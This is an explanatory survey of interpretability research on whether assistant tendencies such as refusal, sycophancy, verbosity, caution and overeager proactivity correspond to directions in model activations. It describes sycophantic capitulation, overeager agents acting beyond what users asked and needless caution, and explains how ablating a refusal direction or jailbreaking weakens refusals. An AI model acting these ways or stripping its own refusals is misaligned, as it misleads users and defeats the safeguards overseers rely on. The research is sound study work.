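# Whether Hard-to-Suppress Assistant Tendencies Have Identifiable Internal Representations

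## Assistant tendencies, activations and directions

A language model assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that takes a written request and produces a reply one small piece of text at a time. An *assistant tendency* is a way of responding that a trained assistant shows across many requests without anyone asking for it, such as writing long replies or agreeing readily with the user. Users can switch off many of these tendencies with a one-sentence instruction, but others persist. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model as it writes, have tried to find out whether these tendencies correspond to patterns in the model's internal numbers that people can locate, read and change.

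### Five tendencies

*Refusal* is declining a request. For example, someone who has lost the key to a garden shed asks how to open a padlock, and the assistant replies that it can't help. Developers train refusal mainly with harmful requests in mind, but Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, also study how models decline requests that are too incomplete to answer, that need abilities the model lacks, or that treat the model as human.

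*Caution* means holding back while still answering. For example, an assistant asked how long cooked rice keeps gives a figure, then adds two warnings about food poisoning and advice to consult a professional. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, lists several forms of caution as faults. They include needless caveats, vague answers, doing a watered-down version of the task without explanation, and checking in more often than a simple job requires.

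*Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering the user more than the facts support. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with an answer to a question about the health benefits of regular exercise, which opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!"

*Verbosity* is length beyond what the request needs. Bharadwaj and colleagues compare a plain ten-word answer with a padded forty-one-word answer to the same exercise question. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) write the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient, then count how many more characters a reply uses. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, "Canberra" is enough, and a paragraph on why it isn't Sydney is excess.

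*Proactivity* is doing or offering something that nobody requested. For example, a programmer asks for one bug to be fixed, and the assistant fixes it, repairs three others and reorganises the file. Askell and colleagues want Claude to point out the other bugs, but not necessarily fix them. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) defines proactivity relative to an instruction, which may fully specify the action, give only a loose goal, or be empty, so whether an edit is proactive depends on what the user asked for. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) use *overeagerness* for a troublesome form of proactivity, in which the assistant pursues the user's own goals through surprising, sometimes reckless actions that go beyond what a reasonable user would expect. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, treat such actions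 as a problem of authorisation, separate from lack of ability.

### How training instils them

A model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using example conversations and judgements about which replies are better. Developers deliberately train some tendencies at this stage, and refusal is the clearest example. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes the behaviour the company trains its models towards, including defaults that users and developers can override, and Anthropic uses its constitution in a similar way.

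Other tendencies come from preference data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and a *reward model* learns to give the preferred replies higher scores. In the usual formulation, the probability that a rater prefers reply 1 to reply 2 is σ(s₁ − s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the scores and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Developers then train the assistant to write replies that score well, which reinforces whatever goes with a high score, whether or not it is useful.

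Bharadwaj and colleagues traced one way this happens. In data behind widely used reward models, when only one of two replies had a list-like structure, raters chose that reply 65.5% of the time. The researchers also built pairs of replies that differed mainly in one feature, such as length or flattery. On average, such features correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's, so the models favored features that people, if anything, slightly disliked. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF also greatly amplifies a slight length skew in the data. For sycophancy, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites earlier work showing that raters are more likely to prefer replies that match a user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cautions that the evidence on what drives the increase in sycophancy is mostly observational.

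Preference scores don't explain every assistant tendency. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models and found that all of them scored answers lower for expressing uncertainty, and several newer ones also scored wordy answers lower. Training an assistant to maximize those scores should make it hedge less, so its cautious phrasing probably comes from something else, perhaps safety training. There is only a tentative explanation for proactivity. Lim and Neo report that Moonshot AI, the developer of the model Kimi K3, suspects that this tendency comes from training on long tasks.

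### What "hard to suppress" means

A tendency can persist despite an instruction, a direct change to the model's internal numbers, or further training. Papers call all of these "resistance", but resistance to one is weak evidence of resistance to the others.

*Resistance to an instruction* means that a tendency persists when the prompt tells the model to stop. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) opens with the example of a model that is told to name the capital of France without using the word "Paris" but often answers "Paris". Such failures are not typical. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), a study based on the party game Taboo, the small model Gemma-3-4b avoided the forbidden words in 98.5% of its descriptions when it had the list beforehand and in 34.0% when it had no list. Models have more trouble with instructions that conflict with their habits. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*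 (2026) reports compliance above 99% for coding rules that agreed with a model's usual patterns, and a gap of 9.3 percentage points for rules that went against them. Borisov and colleagues cite an earlier finding that GPT-4, told to be concise, still used more words than necessary about half the time on some tasks.

*Resistance to steering* means that the tendency survives when researchers add a fixed pattern to the model's internal numbers while it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards irrelevant subjects, such as body positions during a question about probability. In 3.8% of its responses, Llama-3.3-70B broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and started again with a better answer while still being steered. There were no restarts in 7,892 trials without steering. The experiment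 shows that a model can recover from steering, but not whether verbosity or sycophancy would resist it in the same way, because the researchers were not trying to suppress a tendency.

*Resistance to further training* means that a tendency remains, or soon returns, after training on examples of the opposite. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) found that models moved back towards their original, pretrained behaviour more easily than they had moved away from it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) restates the explanation that there is far more pretraining text than post-training data, so the pretraining text has more influence. If that is right, the habits most resistant to training are those of the pretrained model, and a tendency instilled only by post-training should be fairly easy to train away.

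Refusal may be intended to withstand instructions yet still be weakened by changing a model's activations. OpenAI's document sets some rules that no user may override, so a user's instruction is not supposed to switch off the refusals that follow from them. But Joad and colleagues describe earlier work in which subtracting a single direction from a model's activations reduced its refusal of harmful requests.

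There is no agreed measure of resistance in any of these senses. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) comes close to one for steering. It calls a trait "natural" if the unsteered model scores at least 70 out of 100 for it and steering towards the trait adds no more than 10 points. But Zeng, Emami and Choi chose the cutoffs themselves, and the test measures how far steering can raise a trait's score, while a test of suppression would need to measure how far the score can fall.

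### Activations, directions and a toy example

A model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers, several thousand in a typical model, and updates the list at each of its *layers*, the successive stages of the computation. These lists are the *activations*. Each layer adds its result to the existing list, so the list is a running total, called the *residual stream*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the residual stream as a shared communication channel that the model's components read from and write to. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's list into probabilities for the next token, adds a token to the text, and repeats the process.

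An activation h is a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A *direction* is a fixed vector in that space. Interest in directions rests on the *linear representation hypothesis*. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives a version in which models encode high-level concepts, such as sentiment or honesty, as linear directions or low-dimensional subspaces. Simple arithmetic is enough to measure and alter a concept when the hypothesis holds. The same arithmetic produces a vector even when the hypothesis fails, but that vector may not represent anything in particular.

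The commonest way to obtain a direction is the *difference in means*:

v = (average h with the behaviour) − (average h without it)

Suppose each activation had only three numbers, and activations averaged (3, 1, 2) for verbose answers and (1, 1, 1) for terse ones. The difference is v = (2, 0, 1). Its length is √(2² + 0² + 1²) = √5, and dividing v by √5 gives the unit vector r, which has length 1 and the same direction as v.

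The *projection* of an activation h onto the direction r is h · r, the sum of the products of their matching entries. For a new activation (2, 3, 2), the projection is (4 + 0 + 2)/√5 = 6/√5, or about 2.68. The verbose average projects to about 3.58 and the terse average to about 1.34, so this activation is somewhat nearer the verbose end. Its middle entry is the largest but has no effect, because v is zero there.

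*Cosine similarity* compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is the dot product a · b divided by the product of the two lengths, which gives 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Between (2, 3, 2) and v it is about 0.65. Doubling the activation to (4, 6, 4) would double the projection and leave the cosine unchanged. Researchers mostly use it to check whether two directions, extracted from different data, are nearly the same.

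Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give a reason for preferring averages to more complex methods. Given pairs of activations, h₊ with the behaviour and h₋ without it, the single vector v that best moves each h₋ to its h₊ is the average of h₊ − h₋. This choice minimises the average squared error ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖², because the mean of a set of points minimises the average squared distance to them. One rival method uses the axis along which the differences vary most, which can be almost perpendicular to the behaviour. Another trains a classifier and uses its weights, which may point roughly the right way but have the wrong length. When they steered Llama-7B-Chat towards accepting correction from people, the average probability of the intended answer was 85.7% with averages, 79.5% with the classifier and 64.3% with the axis of greatest variation. The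 proof concerns the average error over all pairs, so steering can still go badly on single examples.

### Steering and removal

*Steering* adds a multiple of the direction to the activation as the model writes:

h → h + αv

A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative one should weaken it. With α = −1, the toy activation becomes (0, 3, 1) and its projection drops from 2.68 to 0.45. Joad and colleagues used refusal directions of unit length and set α to 100 for Gemma-2-9B and 2.5 for Llama-3-8B. A model that needs a large α may simply have larger activations, so α alone can't be used to compare resistance across models.

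*Removal*, which papers call ablation, subtracts the whole component along the direction:

h → h − (h · r)r

In the example, removing the direction gives (2, 3, 2) − (6/5)(2, 0, 1) = (−0.4, 3, 0.8), whose projection onto the direction is zero. Joad and colleagues steer at one chosen layer but remove the direction at every layer, because a later layer could otherwise add it back.

Removing the direction sets the projection to zero, but the terse answers in the example have a projection of 1.34. Removal therefore moves the activation well past the terse answers, to a region that ordinary writing may never produce. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) notes that an edited activation is not guaranteed to land somewhere meaningful, and reports that removal can make some models produce nonsense.

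### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the text from a model's activations. The model stays frozen, and the probe reads its activations without changing them. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) notes that probes are often linear or logistic regressions. They are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes a common procedure, which is to train one probe per layer to see where the property is easiest to read. A high score means that the information is present in the activations, but it does not show whether the model uses it. The same survey follows probing with causal tests.

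Unlike a probe, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) doesn't need labelled examples. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a very large dictionary. For example, the toy activation (2, 3, 2) is (2, 0, 1) plus three times (0, 1, 0) plus (0, 0, 1), with a weight of zero on every other vector in the dictionary. Each dictionary entry is an *SAE feature* with its own direction, which researchers can add or remove like any other. Researchers name each feature afterwards, based on the text that activates it, and McKenzie and colleagues warn that automatically generated names are unreliable for many features.

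### Contrastive extraction

To take a difference in means, researchers need replies that show the tendency and replies that don't. Contrastive extraction gets both from the same model. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated version that uses a trait's name and a short description to generate prompts for opposite behaviours. These are typically system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) lists several such pairs. In the pair for impoliteness, one prompt tells the model to reply abruptly and without pleasantries, and the other tells it to use greetings, closings and a warm tone. For verbosity, the pair might be "explain everything at length" and "use as few words as possible".

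The model answers the same questions under both prompts. A *judge*, another language model, scores how strongly each reply shows the trait, and researchers discard replies that don't fit their prompt. They then average the residual stream over the tokens of each remaining reply, average the results over each set of replies, and subtract one set's average from the other's. This gives one vector per layer. Researchers use steering to find which layer works best, which for Zeng and colleagues was most often layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. They also use steering to check the result. When Anthropic's researchers added their sycophancy vector, the model began to flatter the user.

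Filtering matters a good deal for tendencies that are hard to suppress. Suppose half the replies under the terse prompt were verbose anyway. In the toy example, the "terse" average would shift to (2, 1, 1.5) and the difference would shrink to (1, 0, 0.5), half its proper length. A judge can remove the verbose replies, but it can't supply the missing terse ones. Zeng and colleagues met the extreme case with the trait "evil". They had no replies showing the trait because gpt-oss-20b refused to write that way. With a tendency that persists despite instructions, the shortage would instead be among the replies that are supposed to lack the tendency.

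Other researchers create the contrast by varying the requests. Joad and colleagues compared 32 prompts that called for refusal with 32 harmless ones, reading the activation at a fixed token near the start of the reply. A direction found this way may reflect the requests' subject matter as well as refusal. Using opposite system prompts keeps the questions constant, but the resulting vector may partly reflect the instructions themselves.

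## What it takes to show that a tendency has a direction

When researchers find a vector that makes a model flatter its users, they often conclude that the model represents sycophancy along that vector. Successful steering doesn't establish this by itself. The full argument has five premises:

1. The contrast isolates the tendency, so the two sets of activations differ in little else.
2. The direction separates replies with the tendency from replies without it on unseen prompts.
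3. Adding the direction produces the behaviour.
4. Removing the direction abolishes the behaviour.
5. Other behaviours stay put when researchers add or remove the direction.

A vector can satisfy some of these premises but not others, and each premise needs different controls to detect a failure.

### Isolating the tendency

A difference in means can also reflect the subject matter of the requests or the instructions used to produce the replies. For example, if the sycophantic replies were mostly about politics and the candid ones mostly about arithmetic, the vector could appear to detect sycophancy but fail when tested on political questions alone.

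One check is to produce the contrast in several ways and compare the results. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, did this with Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions, each set about one behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a longer account of the same work, gives the example of short-sightedness, where the model chooses between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week. To elicit a behaviour or its opposite, the researchers filled in the answer, added an instruction, or showed five worked examples. They used these methods alone and in combination, which gave seven types of prompt.

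Cosine similarities between the seven vectors for the same dataset ranged from 0.07, which is almost perpendicular, to 0.86, even though all seven should capture the same behaviour. Braun suggests that prompts with and without a filled-in answer give different vectors because choosing an answer and continuing the text after one involve different computations.

When the prompts included instructions but no filled-in answer, ten pairs were enough to fix the vector's direction in most datasets, because the differences between the paired activations agreed closely. But these vectors steered no more reliably than the others. The extra agreement may have come from the instruction itself, which the pairs had in common, so a consistent difference between the prompts can look like a consistent representation of the trait.

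### Reading the direction on unseen prompts

A direction has one adjustable number per dimension, usually far more than there are examples. With a single example of each kind, the line from one to the other separates them perfectly, however they are labeled. The effect is weaker with dozens of examples but still present, because each example contributes to the average for its own group. A high score on the examples used to find the direction is therefore poor evidence that the tendency has one.

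The basic control is to score the direction on questions that weren't used to compute it. Holding out single replies isn't enough if other replies to the same question remain, because they share most of their text. Researchers can also shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure to see what range of scores meaningless labels produce. If the real labels do no better, there may still be a direction that the procedure is too weak to find. To test for that, researchers run the same procedure on a difference they know is present in the activations.

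In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) applied all of these controls to one form of sycophancy, in which a model gives a correct answer and drops it when the user objects. They tested Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, with about 1.5 billion and 1 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on questions from a pool of 300 general-knowledge questions. After each answer, the user objected with plain doubt ("Are you sure?"), a claim to expertise, a complaint that the answer was upsetting, or an appeal to what everyone else had said. A judge model then recorded whether the second reply switched to a wrong answer, kept the first one, or abandoned it without giving another.

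After a correct first answer, Qwen flipped in 41.8% of cases and Llama in 43.1%. The same objections led to a correct answer in only 12.5% and 14.0% of cases when the first answer was wrong. Qwen flipped most often after plain doubt, and Llama after the emotional complaint.

To look for a direction, Aamir and Bin Adil recorded the residual stream at every layer for the last token of the prompt, just before the second answer. Some questions led to more flips than others, so a simple comparison of flips with holds would partly have reflected what the questions were about. So they took the difference in activations between flips and holds within each question that had both, and averaged it over 48 such questions for Qwen and 40 for Llama. They decided in advance that, to pass, the direction had to reach an AUROC of 0.70 on held-out questions and beat the average shuffled-label score by more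 than two standard deviations.

A pilot with Qwen shows how misleading the uncontrolled score can be. Using 26 flips and 26 holds from 13 questions, the direction scored 0.814 on its own examples, with scores of 0.7 to 0.8 at every layer. When Aamir and Bin Adil held out whole questions, the score fell to 0.53, within the range for shuffled labels. The uncontrolled score at the selected layer also fell as they collected more data, from 0.79 with 52 examples to 0.62 with 355.

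The full experiment gave these AUROC values:

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| On its own examples | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| On held-out questions, best layer | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Threshold from shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Pass mark | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Known direction, held-out questions | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The known direction was the difference between prompts with an objection and prompts without one.

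Neither model came near the pass mark, and Llama's score was within the range that shuffled labels could produce. Qwen's 0.582 narrowly beat its shuffled-label threshold, but it was the highest score from 28 layers. The shuffled scores averaged 0.504, which suggests that they were not also chosen from the best layer. Even if the signal is real, it ranks a random flip above a random hold only 58% of the time.

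The perfect score for the known direction shows that the procedure worked, but this was an easy test because an objection changes the length and format of the prompt. The procedure could still miss a faint signal. But Aamir and Bin Adil point out that a score of about 0.62 to 0.65 would have comfortably cleared the shuffled-label thresholds, so a moderate signal should have been visible.

The result covers two very small models, one position in the text and one kind of linear probe. Both models always chose the most likely next token, so the prompt alone determined whether they would flip. The activations must have contained the relevant information in some form. It may have been spread over several tokens or dimensions, or been easier to find in the attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Larger models may also differ. Because the direction failed the test,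 Aamir and Bin Adil did not try removing it. Their study is good evidence against a strong capitulation direction at that position in these two models. It also gives reason to doubt any direction tested only on the examples used to find it, at least when the sample is this small.

### Adding the direction

Reports of steering often give the average effect, which can hide many failures. Braun and colleagues measured the effect on each question separately. They used *logits*, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them to probabilities. For each question, they computed

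m = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

with and without steering. If m rises, steering has made the intended answer more likely relative to the other one.

On average, m rose for all seven types of prompt, but it fell on about a third of the questions, where steering had the opposite of the intended effect. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across the datasets. It varied little with the type of prompt, from 29% to 43%. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one type of prompt were mostly hard to steer with the others, but the correlation was much weaker for individual questions, and sometimes negative. Two vectors for the same behaviour could therefore do equally well on average but fail on different questions.

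Two geometric measures predicted which behaviours would steer well. One is *directional agreement*, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the individual differences that produced it. For example, the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) average to (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with that average. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) are just as long, but they average to (1, 0), with a cosine similarity of only 0.32, because most of each difference cancels out. Braun found the same cancellation in the model, where the individual differences were about twice as long as their average for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable.

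The other measure is *separability*, or how far apart the two sets of activations lie along the steering direction compared with the spread within each set:

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average projections with and without the behaviour, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. The projections formed two distinct clusters for behaviours that steered well and overlapping clusters for the others. Higher values of either measure went with larger effects and fewer reversals.

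Braun's explanation is that steering adds the same vector every time, so it works only if most activations need roughly the same change. A behaviour that takes a different form in each context has no such common change, and better prompts can't create one. The evidence for this is a correlation in one model on multiple-choice questions, as Braun acknowledges. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no similar pattern when they steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours in open-ended answers. The correlation between steering success and the gap between positive and negative examples was −0.045. However, they didn't divide that gap by the spread of the examples, so this result doesn't directly contradict Braun's.

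Even reliable steering needs a comparison with random vectors of the same length, because a large enough change in any direction can alter what a model writes. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the model OLMo towards or away from story events labelled "social". At the highest strength, a random vector lowered the measure of social events by 7.8 percentage points. The intended direction still passed the test, with effects of +33.9 and −24.9 points relative to the random vector. However, the comparison used only one random vector, and another might have had a different effect.

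Random vectors can also appear to succeed at a task. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), they produced modest gains on three tasks, including JailbreakBench, a test that uses harmful requests. When the steering strength varied with the context, they also partly succeeded on film reviews but failed on several other tasks. Some of the effect that researchers credit to the direction may come from adjusting the strength so flexibly.

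### Why many vectors can have the same effect

A vector that beats random ones may still not be the only vector with its effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that infinitely many vectors can steer a model in the same way. Their proof treats the later layers as approximately linear, which is reasonable for small changes. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in an activation into the resulting change in the logits, o. Then

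o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, adding v₀ to v does not change the output, because J(v + v₀) = Jv. The same holds for every multiple of v₀, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as v. In the earlier toy example, suppose that the later layers do not use the middle entry. The vector (2, 5, 1) would then steer exactly as (2, 0, 1) does, although their cosine similarity is only 0.41.

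The proof works only if a suitable v₀ exists. J changes from prompt to prompt, so two vectors are fully equivalent only if the difference between them has no effect on any prompt. To estimate how many dimensions such a difference could lie in, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how activations varied over 200 prompts. They found variation along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B, and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. But the later layers might respond to changes in directions in which ordinary activations don't vary, and Venkatesh and Kurapath concede that they have not formally connected the variation in activations to the later layers' response.

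They also ran experiments on five traits, including politeness and truthfulness. They added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to each steering vector and compared the resulting texts using trait classifiers. The scores differed by an average of 0.119 standard deviations in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen. Differences below 0.2 are conventionally considered negligible. However, if the steering vectors were much longer than 1, adding the random vector barely changed their direction.

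A separate test used perpendicular vectors of the same length as the steering vector. These moved the logits 54% to 84% as far as the original steering did in Llama, and 85% to 105% as far in Qwen. The outputs were therefore far from identical, so the case for equivalence in practice depends on the classifier scores. Vectors from two different extraction methods also gave similar scores, even when they pointed in quite different directions. The theory predicts this, but it would also happen if neither vector had much effect.

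The mathematical argument undermines the step from "this vector changes the behaviour" to "this vector is how the model represents the behaviour". It doesn't show that the model has no such representation, or that steering is useless. Vectors that steer identically can still be distinguished by using them to detect the behaviour or by removing their components from activations. In the toy example, the projection onto (2, 5, 1) depends mostly on the middle entry, so the vector would be a poor detector of verbosity if that entry varied for unrelated reasons. Subtracting each vector's component from an activation would also give different results.

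### Removing the direction

Adding a direction shows that it can cause a behaviour, and removing it tests whether the behaviour normally depends on it. A tendency may survive removal because other directions also carry it, which is a particular concern with sycophancy. It may also survive because the model never used the direction, even though researchers could detect the tendency from it.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model uses a direction. Eftekharizadeh took multiple-choice questions and added a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. Three models then chose that option more often, by 64 to 68 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh then asked the models to explain their answers, and tested whether the explanations depended on a direction that encoded which option the expert had named.

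In Llama-3.2-3B, the expert's choice was easy to read from the fitted directions, which accounted for about 95% of the relevant variation on held-out questions. Removing the direction also had a small but measurable effect on the first token of the explanation, about 0.28% of the effect of changing the expert's choice in the prompt. The direction passed by the standard that this effect be consistently larger than that of removing a random direction matched to the typical spread of the activations.

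Eftekharizadeh then repeated the procedure with scrambled labels for the expert's choice. Removing the resulting direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the original effect, above the preset limit of 50%. Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on which option the expert had named. Scrambled labels are a stricter control than a random vector because they keep the same activations and fitting procedure.

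Controls can also mislead if the edits differ in size. Removing a direction r of length 1 from an activation h moves it by |h · r|, so two directions of the same length can produce edits of different sizes. Removing (2, 0, 1)/√5 from the toy activation (2, 3, 2) moves it by 2.68, while removing (0, 1, 0) moves it by 3. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the random direction changed the activations about 1.9 times as much as removing the real one. With scrambled labels the ratio was between 0.83 and 1.04, so unequal edits don't explain that result. Eftekharizadeh recommends reporting the size of the edits as well as the length of the vectors.

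A comparison with the smaller Llama-3.2-1B gives another reason not to treat readability as evidence of use. The expert's choice was almost as easy to read in that model, but the expert's sentence changed its answer less than half as often. Still, a failed removal test leaves open whether a model uses the information, because the model might use it at another layer or in a form that no single direction captures.

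### Effects on other behaviours

Steering against a verbosity direction should shorten replies without making them wrong or incoherent. If steering damages the text in general, a tendency may disappear only because of that damage. For example, replies may be short because they are fragments, or a model may stop refusing requests because it produces nonsense. A judge who scores only the target tendency could count either as a success.

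Bas and Novak found that such damage was common. Averaged over all their trials, steered answers scored 44.0 out of 100 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence. When they prompted for the same behaviours, relevance was 78.6 in one model and 82.4 in another, and coherence was about 88. As they increased the steering strength, the target trait typically grew stronger and then weaker, while relevance and coherence only declined. At the strength with the highest trait score, answers may therefore already be considerably less relevant and coherent.

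To expose this failure, researchers need to score relevance, coherence and unrelated skills at the same steering strength they use to measure the tendency, then repeat all the measurements with a random vector of equal length. They also need to measure related tendencies. If one vector reduces response length, hedging and refusals by similar amounts, it probably doesn't represent verbosity in particular.

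## Refusal: one direction or several

Refusal is the assistant tendency with the strongest evidence for a single direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported that one vector could turn refusal on or off in each chat model they tested. Later studies found several distinct directions that affect refusal, though many of them have much the same effect on how often a model refuses.

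### The single direction of 2024

Arditi and colleagues computed a direction by subtracting a model's mean activation on harmless instructions from its mean activation on harmful ones. Adding this direction to the activations made models refuse even harmless requests, and removing it made them stop refusing harmful ones. The direction was therefore both sufficient and necessary for refusal.

However, the models refused the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones, so the direction found by contrasting them might represent harmfulness, the decision to refuse, or a mixture of the two. The removal test also covered only harmful requests, but assistants decline requests for other reasons too, such as missing information.

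In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) removed the refusal direction from seven chat models and tested them on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Every model's score fell, for example from 61.1 to 52.8 in Gemma-2-9B. General damage is an unlikely explanation, because Arditi and colleagues had found little change on other benchmarks. The direction probably also carries some information that matters for truthful answers.

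### Recognising harm and refusing

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied cases where models mistakenly answered harmful instructions or refused harmless ones. The researchers read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that follow the instruction. At each position, they checked whether the activations for these mistakes were closer to those for harmful instructions the model had refused or to those for harmless instructions it had answered.

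Activations grouped by harmfulness at the end of the instruction, and by whether the model was about to refuse at the end of the prompt. A harmful request that the model went on to answer therefore lay near other harmful requests at the first position and near harmless ones at the second.

Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction from the first position. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was about 0.1, so the two were almost perpendicular. Yet adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so a researcher who measured only refusal rates could easily have taken them for the same direction.

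To distinguish them, the researchers described a user's request to the model and asked whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Their slides give these typical results:

| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, such as making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

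The second row is more informative. If the refusal direction represented harmfulness, adding it to a harmful request should have left the answer at "Certainly". Instead the answer became "No", which denies that the request is harmful. The direction seems to promote words of refusal, even where those words mean something else. In a forum post also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers accept that the direction's effect may be shallower than a "true refusal", and leave open whether models represent the general idea of declining to answer.

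A model can stop refusing while its activations still represent the request as harmful. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, reduced the refusal signal but left the activations close to those of other harmful requests. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions also had little effect on how they represented harmfulness.

Joad and colleagues found further evidence of a mixture in Gemma-2-9B. They compared harmful prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts that it answered, which holds harmfulness roughly constant. The resulting direction had an average cosine similarity of only 0.47 with the usual "refusal direction", which compares refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones. They read the activations just before the reply, where Zhao and colleagues found that refusal dominates, so the usual direction probably reflects harmfulness as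 well as refusal even there.

Harmfulness may not have a single direction either. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more across types of risk than refusal directions did. An exploratory post, *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, reports a similar pattern in another model, where the directions for different harms were related but did not converge on a single direction.

### The same direction in other languages

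The refusal direction does not seem to depend mainly on English words such as "sorry", since it also works in other languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages and found that removing the English direction reduced refusal in all of them. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai also worked across languages, and the vectors were roughly parallel. Some of this similarity could come from the translated prompts' shared subject matter, but that alone would not explain why removing one language's direction weakens refusal in another.

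*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, which have plenty of training text, but only 43.9% in low-resource ones. Harmful prompts could still be distinguished from harmless ones using the models' activations, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages.

Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker refusals to poorer separation between harmful and harmless prompts in languages other than English. The two findings are compatible because a probe needs only a small, consistent difference, which may be too weak to trigger a refusal. Adding the direction could restore refusal, and the amount needed differed between high- and low-resource languages, as expected if the signal were present but varied in strength.

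### Cones of refusal directions

A difference in means may be only one of many vectors with the same effect, so Wollschläger and colleagues searched directly for vectors that control refusal. They required that adding more of a vector make refusal steadily more likely, and that removing it stop the model from refusing harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones.

They found regions of such vectors, which they call *cones*. Given n perpendicular vectors b₁, …, bₙ of length 1, the cone contains every nonzero vector of the form

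r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, where every λᵢ ≥ 0

In two dimensions, the cone is the quarter of the plane between b₁ and b₂. The weights can't be negative because subtracting b₁ would work against refusal. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested.

The limit of five dimensions depends partly on how weak an effect one counts. The researchers tested 256 random vectors from each cone, and the least effective ones became weaker as the number of dimensions grew. This happened faster in smaller models.

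Perpendicular directions need not correspond to separate mechanisms. Suppose activations have two entries and later layers use only the first. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but adding either one raises the first entry by the same amount. Perpendicular directions can also affect each other. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, and removing either one changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers.

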